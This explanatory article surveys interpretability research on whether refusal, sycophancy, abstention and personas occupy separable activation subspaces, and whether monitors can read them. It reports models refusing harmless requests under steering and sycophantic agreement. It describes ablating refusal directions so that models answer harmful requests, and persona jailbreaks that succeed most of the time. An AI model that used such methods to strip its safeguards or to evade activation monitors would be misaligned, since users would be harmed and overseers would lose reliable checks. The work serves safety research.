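# Whether a Language Model's Behavioral Modes Occupy Separable Subspaces, and Whether Oversight Can Use Them

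## What does it mean for a behavior to occupy its own subspace?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Developers train it further to act as an assistant, which answers most requests and refuses some. It may also flatter the user, agree with a plainly false claim, speak as a character from a novel, or mislead. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally, want to know whether each of these behaviors produces its own pattern in the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. If so, a monitor could read those numbers while the model runs and flag a deceptive answer whose wording looks harmless.

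A behavior's subspace is usually described geometrically. At each step, the model's internal numbers form a vector, a point in a space of thousands of dimensions. A behavior might correspond to movement along a few directions, and all the points reachable by combining those directions form a subspace. Refusal would then have one subspace and flattery another, and either could change without the other. An aircraft's altitude (one dimension) and its position on the map (two dimensions) are independent in roughly this way. Whether behaviors separate this neatly has to be tested, and the answer depends on how strictly one defines "its own".

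### Activations and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of layers. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns each token a vector. Each layer computes an update from that vector and the vectors of earlier tokens, then adds the update to the token's vector. This running vector is called the residual stream. Its value for one token at one layer is called an activation, which has about four thousand coordinates in a mid-sized open model.

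Researchers usually look in the residual stream because, as Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, it has already gathered information from all the earlier text and carries signals about the tokens the model is likely to produce next. But its individual coordinates mean little. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that one can apply a random linear transformation to a model's word vectors, undo it in the weights that follow, and get an identical model with entirely different coordinates. They say the same applies to the residual stream. So researchers look for meaningful directions, which may run at any angle to the coordinate axes.

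### What counts as a behavioral mode

A behavioral mode is a recurring way of behaving, such as refusing, flattering, deceiving or playing a character. It is distinct from the topic of the text and from any single output.

Topic is the larger nuisance in practice. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) ran a model from Google's Gemma 2 family on 948 situations involving social pressure, each under four instructions: three styles of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and a neutral baseline. For the same situation under two different styles, the activations had a cosine of about 0.99, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction and 0 means they are at right angles. The activation therefore depended mostly on the situation and very little on the style. To isolate the mode, Jain and colleagues subtracted the activation under the neutral instruction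 for the same situation and studied the difference. Without this kind of matching, a researcher who compares, for example, deceptive answers about finance with honest answers about cooking may well end up with a detector for finance instead of deception.

The same distinction applies to refusal, which is a mode, and harmfulness, which belongs to the content of a request. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a distinct direction for each, although harmful requests and refusals often occur together. Pushing activations along the harmfulness direction can make a model treat harmless instructions as harmful, whereas pushing along the refusal direction tends to produce a refusal without changing whether the model represents the request as harmful.

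A model's output is also an unreliable guide to its mode, because two modes can produce the same words. Suppose one user says that 7 + 5 = 12 and another says that 18 − 12 = 5. The model agrees with both, although it answers the second problem correctly when nobody suggests a wrong answer. Vennemeyer and colleagues call the first reply genuine agreement and the second sycophantic agreement. The difference is whether the reply matches the answer the model would otherwise give. This ambiguity in the text is much of the reason to examine the model's internals.

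Some researchers go further and tie modes to characters. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) builds on the view that language models infer and simulate agents, or personas, rather than only continuing surface text. On that view, flattery may be a trait of whichever character the model is producing. Either way, the researcher draws the boundaries between modes. Jain and colleagues assembled their three styles from traits in a personality inventory, and they note that psychology has no established classification of exactly those three styles. A network's behavior may not divide along the same lines.

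### Finding a direction and changing it

The simplest way to find a direction for a mode is the difference in means. One collects activations from examples that show the behavior and from examples that do not, averages each group, and subtracts:

w = (mean activation with the behavior) − (mean activation without it)

The score of a new activation h is the dot product h · w, which multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and sums the results. Any classifier that uses such a weighted sum is a linear probe. The weights can come from a difference in means or from a training procedure such as logistic regression, which adjusts them until they predict the labels well.

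Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. Calculating AUROC doesn't require choosing a score at which to raise an alarm. This makes it convenient for comparing probes but somewhat removed from actual monitoring, which does require that choice.

Directions can also be used to change a model's behavior. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation during the run, h′ = h + αw, where a positive α should strengthen the behavior and a negative one should weaken it. Steering takes little compute, but its effects are inconsistent. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) reports that it has the intended effect on average for many behaviors, but a negligible or opposite effect on some prompts.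 Ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along the direction, so the size of the change depends on the activation, whereas steering adds the same vector every time. If u is the direction scaled to length 1, the ablated activation is h − (h · u)u.

A single direction may be too few to represent a behavior. In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) model each behavior as a subspace of k dimensions. They write matched pairs of prompts, one that elicits the behavior and one that suppresses it, and subtract the final-token activations within each pair. They use the k directions along which these differences vary most. With k = 2, they recovered structure that a single direction missed. Ablating a subspace removes the components along all k directions instead of just one.

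### The linear representation hypothesis and superposition

All of these tools presuppose that properties lie along directions in the first place. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that they do. In the version of Elhage and colleagues, a network represents each feature of its input by a direction, and an activation is the sum of the directions of all the features present, each multiplied by its strength. ("Feature" is a loose term here for any property that the network represents.)

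*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all features are linear directions, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version is false. For instance, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. Many cases support the weak version, including refusal and sycophancy, but it is very hard to refute because its defenders can always reply that a failed case was not among the "some". The circle is a weaker objection to subspaces than to directions, because a linear feature can have more than one dimension (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026, *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*) and the circle fits in a plane.

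Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, asks how a network with only thousands of dimensions per layer can represent the millions of concepts it seems to have. A space of n dimensions has at most n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with n. Superposition is the storage of more features than there are dimensions, using directions that are not quite orthogonal. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in very small networks that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented only the two most important ones, in perpendicular directions. It represented all five, arranged as a pentagon, when each was absent 90% of the time. Superposition causes interference, in which one active feature slightly disturbs the readings of others. Elhage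 and colleagues say it is unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

Superposition motivates another tool, the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. It rests on the hypothesis, stated in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), that dense activations are sparse combinations of many more meaningful directions. Unlike a difference in means, a sparse autoencoder doesn't need labeled examples of a behavior, so it can find features that nobody thought to look for.

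If real models do pack features this way, we can't expect two behavioral modes to be perfectly orthogonal. It is more useful to ask how far from orthogonal they are and whether that matters.

### Three senses of "separable"

Two modes are *decodable* if a linear probe can distinguish their activations. This is the easiest standard to meet and the most prone to false positives. When an activation has more coordinates than there are training examples, a probe can generally fit any labels, so only its score on new examples counts. Even an excellent score shows only that the activations contain the information. Lee and colleagues stress the difference between forming a representation and using it, because a probe can find a property in the activations that plays no part in producing the output.

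Two modes are *geometrically* separate if their subspaces barely overlap. To measure this, describe each subspace by k vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another, and write them as the columns of matrices B and B′. Then

overlap = (1/k) · ‖BᵀB′‖²

where the double bars stand for the Frobenius norm. In words: take the dot product of every column of B with every column of B′, square them all, add them up and divide by k. The result equals the average squared cosine of the principal angles, which are the angles between the two subspaces in their closest-matching directions. It is 0 for orthogonal subspaces and 1 for identical ones. For single directions, where k = 1, it is just the squared cosine.

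The overlap is the average share of squared length that remains when a random activation from one subspace is projected onto the other. For two random k-dimensional subspaces in d dimensions, the expected value is k/d, which is tiny when d is much larger than k. Sharma and colleagues measured about 0.0005 for random two-dimensional subspaces in three models, while the overlaps they found between different kinds of refusal were hundreds of times larger. An overlap of 0.1 may therefore look small and still be far above chance. Near-orthogonality by itself is also poor evidence that two modes are separated by design or by training, because unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are usually nearly orthogonal anyway.

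Two modes are *causally* separate if one can be changed without changing the other. To test this, researchers steer or ablate one mode and count how often each behavior appears in the model's output. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that such a test is necessary because two features may lie in different directions without the model using them independently when it generates text. Jain and colleagues could identify their three styles with 100% accuracy from layer 14 onward, but removing the directions that distinguished a style changed the output by less than 7%.

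Park, Choe and Veitch had earlier proposed a similar scheme which, as Lee and colleagues recount, distinguishes three claims about a single concept: that its contrasting pairs share a subspace, that a linear probe can measure it, and that adding a vector can modify it. They showed that the three claims coincide if angles are measured in a suitable way. But the proof covers only the model's last layer, and experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. Researchers would therefore need to check case by case whether the claims coincide at the layers where most monitors would be placed.

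### A worked example in three dimensions

Suppose activations have three coordinates, with mode A along (1, 0, 0) and mode B along (0.6, 0.8, 0). Both directions have length 1, so their cosine equals their dot product, 0.6. Their overlap is 0.6² = 0.36.

Now suppose the model is in mode B alone, at strength 5. The activation is 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3, 4, 0). A monitor that watches for A by scoring along A's direction reads 3, the same as if A were active at strength 3 and B were absent. An alarm set at 2.5 would therefore go off even though A is inactive.

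A better probe, the vector (1, −0.75, 0), avoids this because it scores B at 3 − 3 = 0 and still scores A at its full strength.

| State of the model | Activation | Score along A's direction, (1, 0, 0) | Score with the corrected probe, (1, −0.75, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at 5 | (5, 0, 0) | 5 | 5 |
| B at 5 | (3, 4, 0) | 3 | 0 |
| A at 2 and B at 5 | (5, 4, 0) | 5 | 2 |
| B at 5, A's direction ablated | (0, 4, 0) | 0 | −3 |

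Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give the general rule that a probe must be orthogonal to the directions of the other features, though those directions need not be orthogonal to one another. Reading a mode and writing it require different vectors. In this example, the best probe for A is not the direction along which A moves the activation. Yao and colleagues make the same point more abstractly. Probes and steering vectors transform differently under a change of coordinates, although both are lists of d numbers and researchers often treat them as interchangeable.

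The correction makes the score noisier. If every coordinate carries independent random noise of the same size, the noise in a score is proportional to the probe's length. The corrected probe has length √(1 + 0.75²) = 1.25, so its score has 25% more noise than the original's, while its response to A stays the same. The increase is larger when the modes' directions are more similar. At a cosine of 0.9, the same construction would more than double the noise.

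The overlap between A and B is a bigger problem for ablation. Removing A's direction from (3, 4, 0) leaves (0, 4, 0), which unintentionally shortens B from length 5 to length 4. Measured along B's own direction, the loss is larger, from 5 to 3.2. Monitoring can also mislead after an intervention. In the last row of the table, the corrected probe gives −3 for a mode that is absent. A and B are therefore decodable, but they are neither orthogonal nor independent under ablation. This kind of dependence, where reading or changing one mode also picks up or changes the other, is called entanglement.

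Whether the damage to B changes the model's behavior depends on how later layers read B. If they read it along its own direction, the value drops to 3.2. If they read it with the vector (0, 1.25, 0), which ignores A, the value is 5 both before and after the ablation. The geometry of A and B doesn't determine how later layers read B, so one has to run the model to find out.

The overlap figure depends on the coordinates used to measure it. If we replace (x, y, z) with (x − 0.75y, 1.25y, z), A lies along (1, 0, 0) and B along (0, 1, 0). Their overlap drops from 0.36 to zero, yet linear probes can extract exactly the same information as before. Rotation and uniform scaling preserve cosines and principal angles, as Yao and colleagues explain, but this kind of stretching does not. The problem is acute inside the attention mechanism, where one can stretch the query and key vectors, which determine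 how tokens attend to one another, without changing the model's outputs. Stretching those vectors doesn't change the residual stream, so overlaps measured there are more reliable, though they still depend on using the ordinary dot product.

Results also depend on how the researcher defines the property. Lee and colleagues cite a network that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes on this network reached only 62–75% accuracy when classifying each square as black or white, but 99% when classifying it as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move. The layer also matters. A study of six properties, including refusal and sycophancy, found that probing and steering both worked best at layer 15 of one 28-layer model. Lee and colleagues therefore propose that anyone claiming a linear representation specify the model, the layer, the exact definition of the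 feature and the data, and whether the claim concerns what a probe can decode or what the model uses. By that standard, the claim that deception has its own subspace must be made more specific before anyone can test it, for example as "in this model, at layer 15, on these prompts, ablating the directions that mark deceptive answers leaves the rate of refusal unchanged".

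## Is refusal one direction or several?

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) found a single direction that controls refusal in each of 13 open chat models, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Other researchers have since found many directions that control refusal, some of them at right angles to one another, but this is easier to reconcile with the single-direction result than it seems.

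### The single-direction result

Arditi and colleagues ran each model on harmful and harmless instructions and recorded the activations at the last few tokens before the reply. They took the difference in mean activation between the two sets of instructions at each layer and token as a candidate direction, then kept the candidate that changed refusal most while disturbing other behavior least.

They then tested the direction by adding it and by ablating it. When they added it, the models began to refuse harmless instructions, which suggested that the direction was sufficient for refusal. One model declined to list three benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous. When they ablated it, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful instructions, which suggested that it was also necessary. The direction also seems fairly general across languages. *Refusal Direction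 Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang et al., 2025) reports that a direction computed from prompts in one language carries over to others.

Showing that a direction is sufficient and necessary for refusal doesn't show that it is the only one, because another direction could also pass both tests. The contrast was also between harmful and harmless requests, not refusals and answers. Because the models refused nearly all the harmful requests, we can't tell from the difference in means whether the direction tracks refusing, noticing harm, or some mixture.

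### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, went looking for other directions. Instead of averaging activations, they used gradient descent, which starts from a random direction and improves it in small steps. They required two properties:

- *Monotonic scaling*: the probability of refusal rises steadily as one adds more of the direction, and falls as one subtracts it.
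- *Surgical ablation*: removing the direction makes the model answer harmful requests that it used to refuse, and leaves its behavior on harmless requests alone.

They then extended the search from single directions to whole regions. Take N directions b₁, …, b_N at right angles to one another and form every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero.

In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction is supposed to control refusal. A two-dimensional cone of this kind is the wedge between two perpendicular arrows, a quarter of the plane. A cone is smaller than a subspace, which would also contain the opposite of each of these directions, and those opposites push the model away from refusing. They tested 256 sampled directions per cone, and the weakest ones controlled refusal much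 less well as the number of dimensions grew. Larger models in the Qwen family supported larger cones. A forum post, *Exploring the multi-dimensional refusal subspace in reasoning models*, likewise reports that directions computed for separate topics had cosines of only about 0.3, and that one direction did not account for refusal in larger models.

Two directions can be perpendicular without being separate mechanisms. To test this, Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction r perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction v. At the point of ablation, removing r cannot change the component along v, because the dot product of r and v is zero. But later layers compute their updates from the altered activation. If one of those updates normally adds to the component along v in response to r, ablating r will shrink that component from then on. They found that ablating either direction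 weakened the other in later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions λ and μ meet it if, at every layer under study,

cos(x, λ) = cos(x after ablating μ, λ)

and the same holds with λ and μ swapped, where x is the activation. In words, removing one direction must not change how strongly the other shows up anywhere downstream. Wollschläger and colleagues added this requirement to their search as a penalty, so the directions they found satisfy it approximately. They found several, each independent of the difference-in-means direction and of the ones before it, though each new direction tended to have a weaker effect on refusal. In a small Gemma model, ablating several of them together did more than ablating one. Combining difference-in-means directions from different layers brought no such gain, which is decent evidence that the independent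 directions do not all act through the same route.

A search like this could find directions that work when a researcher intervenes on them but that no real prompt reaches. Wollschläger and colleagues checked one of theirs and found input text that moved the activations along it. They also acknowledge that they optimized all the directions toward the same target replies, which may have kept them from finding more distinct mechanisms.

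### Eleven kinds of refusal

The cones all concern requests that the model refuses because they are harmful, but models also decline for other reasons. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) assembles 11 categories of refusal and non-compliance from four datasets. Seven involve safety or content policy, including over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests that look dangerous. In the other four, the request treats the model as a human, needs an ability the model lacks, has no determinate answer, or leaves out essential information.

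In Gemma 2, the directions computed for different categories typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with each other, though a few pairs were close to perpendicular. Squaring the typical cosines gives overlaps of 0.16 to 0.36, compared with roughly 0.0003 expected by chance in a space of about four thousand dimensions. The directions are thus clearly both related and distinct. Sampling noise does not explain the differences, because directions recomputed from other prompts in the same category had average cosines of about 0.97 or more. Some of the similarity may come from the method, since ten of the 11 directions use the same pool of harmless prompts for comparison.

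The table gives Joad and colleagues' results for Gemma 2. The second column compares each category's direction with the direction for general harmful requests. The third shows how many requests Gemma still refused after they ablated a safety direction; it had refused all of them before. The last shows the most common kind of refusal when they steered Gemma along the category's own direction.

| Category | Cosine with general safety direction | Still refused after ablation | Main reason given under steering |
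|---|---|---|---|
| General harmful requests | 1.00 | 11% | Safety |
| Help with crimes | 0.73 | 0% | Safety |
| Hate speech | 0.70 | 0% | Safety |
| Other safety concerns | 0.66 | 15% | Safety |
| Inappropriate topics | 0.65 | 0% | Safety |
| Over-refusal | 0.63 | 4% | Safety |
| Professional advice | 0.51 | 6% | Safety |
| Indeterminate requests | 0.31 | 45% | Inability |
| Unsupported requests | 0.30 | 45% | Inability |
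| Treating the model as human | 0.23 | 45% | Inability |
| Incomplete requests | 0.13 | 34% | Unclear request |

In Gemma, the non-safety categories kept roughly 30% to 50% of their refusals, so these refusals must depend partly on something besides the safety direction. They lost the rest, so the safety direction matters to them too. The split was less clear in Llama 3 and Qwen, where refusal of incomplete requests fell to 11% and 15%, while Llama 3 still refused 43% of the "other safety concerns". The Gemma figures are the cleanest because Joad and colleagues selected the prompts by Gemma's behavior.

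The directions looked much more alike when used for steering. On a balanced set of harmful and harmless prompts, adding any of the 11 directions strongly enough made Gemma refuse at least 92% of both. Joad and colleagues conclude that all the directions act as a single control knob. But any two directions will look alike if both make the model refuse nearly everything. At a moderate strength, the professional-advice direction made Gemma refuse 82% of harmless prompts, compared with 38% for the direction from requests that treat the model as human.

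Most of that gap seems to arise because some directions affect refusal more than others at the same strength. At twice the strength, the "human" direction reached 66% refusal on harmless prompts and 100% on harmful ones, close to the 66% and 98% that the crime direction reached at the original strength. No direction produced many more correct refusals for a given number of wrong ones, and in that sense the trade-offs are nearly identical. The clearest exception was in Qwen, where the direction for incomplete requests barely changed the refusal rate.

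The wording of the refusals did change with the direction. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered along the "human" direction replied that it was an AI and could not act in the real world. When steered along the direction for incomplete requests, it said that it didn't understand the question. To check that the directions did not just reflect subject matter, Joad and colleagues rewrote prompts to keep the topic but invite a different kind of refusal. When they rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities and rebuilt the directions from them, the number of inability-style refusals rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three other rewrites had small effects of the intended kind, and two had none.

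Joad and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders to look for features that were active more often on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. They describe a core of features that all the categories share and a tail of more specialized ones, such as features for harassment or for requests to transcribe audio. When they listed the top 1,000 features for each category at a given layer, any two lists shared between 731 and 977. They put the number common to all 11 lists at about 880, which can't be right because some pairs share fewer than 800. A list of 1,000 is long enough to include many features that barely distinguish refusals from answers, so the core may be smaller than these counts suggest.

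### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

Harmfulness and refusal have separate directions, as the previous section noted. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao et al.) compares a model's activations on harmful requests it accepted and harmless requests it refused with its activations on ordinary cases, where it refused harmful requests and accepted harmless ones. At the last token of the user's instruction, the accepted harmful requests resembled other harmful requests. A few tokens later, at the end of the prompt, they resembled requests that the model was about to answer. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the reverse pattern. The model apparently represents harmfulness first and determines whether to refuse afterwards, in the formatting tokens that follow the user's text.

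In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions had a cosine of only about 0.1, but adding either one makes the model refuse, so a count of refusals can't distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues therefore appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm. They told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise, so "No", which sounds like a refusal, meant that the request was harmless. For a request to make a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not.

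This helps to interpret the original single direction. Arditi and colleagues computed it by contrasting harmful and harmless requests, but used tokens after the instruction, where Zhao and colleagues find mainly refusal. Zhao and colleagues also report that harmfulness directions vary with the type of risk, whereas refusal directions are more consistent, which fits the high cosines among most of the safety categories in Joad and colleagues' data. *HARC* (2026) also treats the two directions as separable, and proposes training that couples them so that a model is more likely to refuse a request it represents as harmful.

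### "I won't" and "I don't know"

A model that says it doesn't know the answer is also declining to answer, which researchers call epistemic abstention. Aaliyan's *Two Refusals or One* compared the directions for abstention and safety refusal in Llama 3.1 8B and found a mean cosine of 0.049 across layers, with a maximum of 0.183. Ablating the safety direction cut safety refusals from 98% to 16% but did not significantly change abstention, which went from 82% to 88%. Ablating the abstention direction had only a weak effect on abstention, even though a linear probe could identify abstention perfectly at the best layer, so it is hard to say what this ablation should have done to safety refusal.

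Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, found more overlap, with cosines of 0.25 to 0.68 across three models. One of these was the Llama model that Aaliyan used, and even their lowest value exceeds Aaliyan's highest. The two studies used different prompts and chose layers differently. Lim and colleagues caution that their harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets, so their refusal direction may partly reflect differences in topic.

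Lim and colleagues still found a clear difference in the replies. They asked the models who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony. With the abstention direction added, Llama replied that there was no record of any such person. With the refusal direction added, it said that it couldn't provide information on that. Yet changing activations along the abstention direction also changed how often the models refused harmful requests. This effect remained after they removed the abstention direction's component along the refusal direction, and its size did not track the cosines between the two directions. They call the two behaviors "distinct but not interventionally independent".

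With better-matched data, the directions have low cosine similarities but still interact. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) built pairs of prompts from shared templates, changing only the part that should make the model decline. The prompts covered ambiguous questions, questions about invented entities that the model cannot know, and harmful requests. In a small Qwen model, the three directions had cosine similarities between 0.09 and 0.19. Steering along the ambiguity direction affected the "don't know" answers but not safety refusals, whereas steering along either of the other two affected all three kinds of response. In one example, the model first said that it did not recall an invented film character. After Itai and colleagues subtracted the safety direction, it confidently named an actress who had supposedly played her.

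### Is the structure linear at all?

In *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models* (2025), Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues argue against describing refusal with linear directions, as all of the work above does. They projected the activations of six small models into a few dimensions, using one linear method and two nonlinear ones, and scored how well harmful and harmless prompts separated. On their scale, 0 means complete overlap and −1 means very strong separation. The best linear scores were between −0.40 and −0.51, and the best nonlinear scores were between −0.60 and −0.89. Some of the nonlinear maps also showed smaller clusters among the harmful prompts.

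The clusters that Hildebrandt and colleagues found are weak evidence against linear directions. Their linear method keeps the directions along which activations vary most, which may not be the ones that separate the two groups. A linear probe trained on the full activations might separate them well. The nonlinear methods preserve local neighborhoods and tend to produce tidy clusters. The study also compared harmful with harmless prompts, not refusals with answers, so the clusters may reflect kinds of harm. The interaction between perpendicular directions that Wollschläger and colleagues measured is stronger evidence of nonlinearity, but it concerns how later layers process a direction, and the direction itself may still be linear.

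### How one knob can have several directions

A small example shows how the findings can be consistent. Suppose activations have three coordinates, and the model declines whenever the first is above 1.5. The second coordinate makes the reply about harm, and the third makes it about inability. Safety refusals lie along (0.71, 0.71, 0) and inability refusals along (0.71, 0, 0.71). The cosine between these directions is 0.5, in the middle of the range that Joad and colleagues found.

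Adding either direction raises the first coordinate by the same amount. Adding enough of either makes the model refuse every request, including harmless ones. The choice of direction changes only the wording of the refusal, so the two have so far acted as a single control over whether the model refuses.

Ablating the safety direction, by contrast, removes every pure safety refusal but only some inability refusals, which is roughly the pattern in the table. An inability refusal of strength 5 is at about (3.5, 0, 3.5). Ablation halves its first coordinate to about 1.8, which is still above 1.5, so the model still declines. At strength 4, the first coordinate would fall to 1.4 and the model would answer.

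A single decision can also produce a cone. Suppose a model refuses when the sum of two coordinates exceeds 6, and a harmful request has coordinates (5, 5). Ablating either coordinate reduces the sum to 5 and stops the refusal. Adding 7 to either coordinate of a harmless request at (0, 0) causes a refusal. The two directions are perpendicular, yet both look necessary and sufficient for refusal, as does every direction in the wedge between them. A five-dimensional cone may therefore reflect one decision with several inputs rather than five separate decisions to refuse.

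In real models, however, later layers let perpendicular directions affect each other, and none of these studies has isolated a single coordinate that decides whether the model refuses. The features that Joad and colleagues found across all their categories could be part of one. If such a coordinate exists, a monitor that reads it could detect that a model is declining, but would need the other coordinates to tell whether the reason is that the user asked for a weapon or that they forgot to attach a file.

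## Do personas lie in a space of their own?

A persona affects almost everything a model writes, from its vocabulary to the advice it gives, while a refusal is only one kind of reply. We would therefore expect personas to take up more directions than refusal and to be harder to separate from the subject and style of the text, and the evidence mostly supports this. Personas differ along a fairly small number of directions, but activations also vary along those directions in ordinary conversation, and the characters a model plays share a good deal with its default Assistant.

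### Mapping 275 characters

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped the personas of three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With help from another language model, they wrote 275 roles, such as *gamer*, *oracle* and *hive*, and 240 questions that different characters should answer differently. One was how the character views people who take credit for others' work. Each role had five system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation). Pairing every prompt with every question gave 1,200 replies per role.

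A language model then judged whether each reply fully played the role, partly played it while still identifying as an AI, or didn't play it at all. Lu and colleagues discarded the last group and averaged the middle-layer activations over all tokens in the remaining replies to get *role vectors*. They averaged each character's full and partial performances separately, so one character could have two vectors. Each model had between 377 and 463 vectors in total.

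They used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the vectors differ most, then the perpendicular direction along which they differ next most, and so on. It took 4 components in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama to cover 70% of the variance between roles, which is very few for spaces with thousands of dimensions. The numbers are this low partly because each vector is an average of up to 1,200 replies, which cancels most of the variation between questions, whereas a monitor has to work with one reply at a time.

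Lu and colleagues also measured activations for 18,777 replies from a collection of ordinary chats. The persona components accounted for only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in those activations, depending on the model. Lu and colleagues suggest the rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the replies.

At least two thirds of the variation thus lies outside persona space, which leaves plenty of room for other modes. But the share inside is large too. A random subspace of the same size would account for less than 10% of the variance even counting all of the several hundred components, and for well under 1% counting only the leading 4 to 19. In most of these chats, presumably, nobody had asked the model to play a character, so its activations should barely vary along these directions if only personas moved them. Subject and tone probably move them too, so that a condolence letter and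 an explanation of a tax form differ along these directions even though the same Assistant wrote both. Personas therefore seem to have a compact subspace that they share with other features of the text. This matters for detectors that rely on it, such as those in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, some of which use only the first three components.

### The Assistant at the edge

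The first component looks much the same in all three models. Characters such as *bard*, *ghost* and *leviathan* are at one end, and *evaluator*, *reviewer* and *consultant* are at the other. The roles' positions on it correlate above 0.92 between any two models. Later components are less similar, and Gemma's third component has almost nothing in common with the other two models' third components.

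Lu and colleagues located the default Assistant by asking the same 240 questions without assigning a role. On each component, they measured its distance from the nearer of the two most extreme roles, as a fraction of the distance between those roles. This was 0.03 on the first component and between 0.27 and 0.50 on the other nine of the top ten. So a model's personas differ mainly in how much they resemble the Assistant. A list of roles with fewer ghosts and leviathans might produce a different first component. But when Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 character traits, the first component again ran from traits one expects of an assistant (*calm*, *methodical*) to traits that developers discourage (*flippant*, *bitter*).

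They then defined the Assistant Axis as a difference in means:

Assistant Axis = (mean activation as the default Assistant) − (mean of the fully role-playing vectors)

At the middle layer, the difference in means has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component in every model tested. The paper recommends using the difference in means for other models, because the first component is not guaranteed to line up with the Assistant in all of them.

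Steering the models along the axis changed their behavior. When Qwen was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally said that an Alibaba laboratory had developed it. When steered away from the Assistant, it said it came from São Paulo. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose. Steering toward the Assistant made the models more resistant to persona-based jailbreaks, which assign the model a character willing to do harm. Without steering, these jailbreaks succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same harmful questions asked directly.

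### Drift during conversations

A model can also leave the Assistant's region without anyone asking it to. Lu and colleagues had other language models play the user in four settings, with 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each. The replies stayed within the Assistant's usual range during coding and writing help, but moved toward the role-playing end in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Lu and colleagues call this shift *persona drift*.

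The model's position on the axis depends more on the user's latest message than on its own previous position, so the movement is not mainly a gradual slide. From an embedding of that message (a vector that summarizes its meaning), Lu and colleagues could predict 53% to 77% of the variance in where the next reply would fall on the axis, but only about 10% of the variance in how far it would move from the previous reply. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the model near the Assistant. It moved away when users disclosed emotional distress, asked for a particular literary voice, or demanded to know what being a model feels like. What a user writes next also depends partly on what the model has just written.

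Drift away from the Assistant makes harmful replies more likely but is not itself harmful. Lu and colleagues had Qwen play a role for one turn and then made a harmful request. The further the first reply was from the Assistant, the more often the model complied, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Replies near the Assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones. Yet the *angel* and *demon* roles are about equally far from the Assistant, so an alarm on the axis would treat them alike, even though the demon complied more often.

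Long coding sessions may be less safe than these results imply. In *ContextEcho* (2026), Ding, Yu and colleagues took 57 real sessions with coding agents, copied the conversation at various points, and asked the copy unrelated personal questions. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler of equal length. A model that denies having preferences after the filler may name Python as its favorite language after a real session, which is a mild departure from the Assistant. On one representative session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower than after filler on a 0-to-3 scale of assistant-like manner. The change was often present at the earliest point tested, and text from unrelated sessions had a similar effect. Ding and colleagues measured only the wording of the answers, so nobody knows whether the activations moved along the Assistant Axis. The two findings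 may also be compatible, because Lu and colleagues examined replies to coding requests, while Ding and colleagues changed the subject first.

### Activation capping

To prevent drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum for the activation's position on the axis. With v as the axis scaled to length 1 and τ as the minimum,

h′ = h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Despite its name, activation capping sets a floor on the score here. If τ is 8 and the activation's score is 5, the minimum in the formula is −3, so the operation adds 3v and raises the score to 8. If the activation's score is 10, nothing changes.

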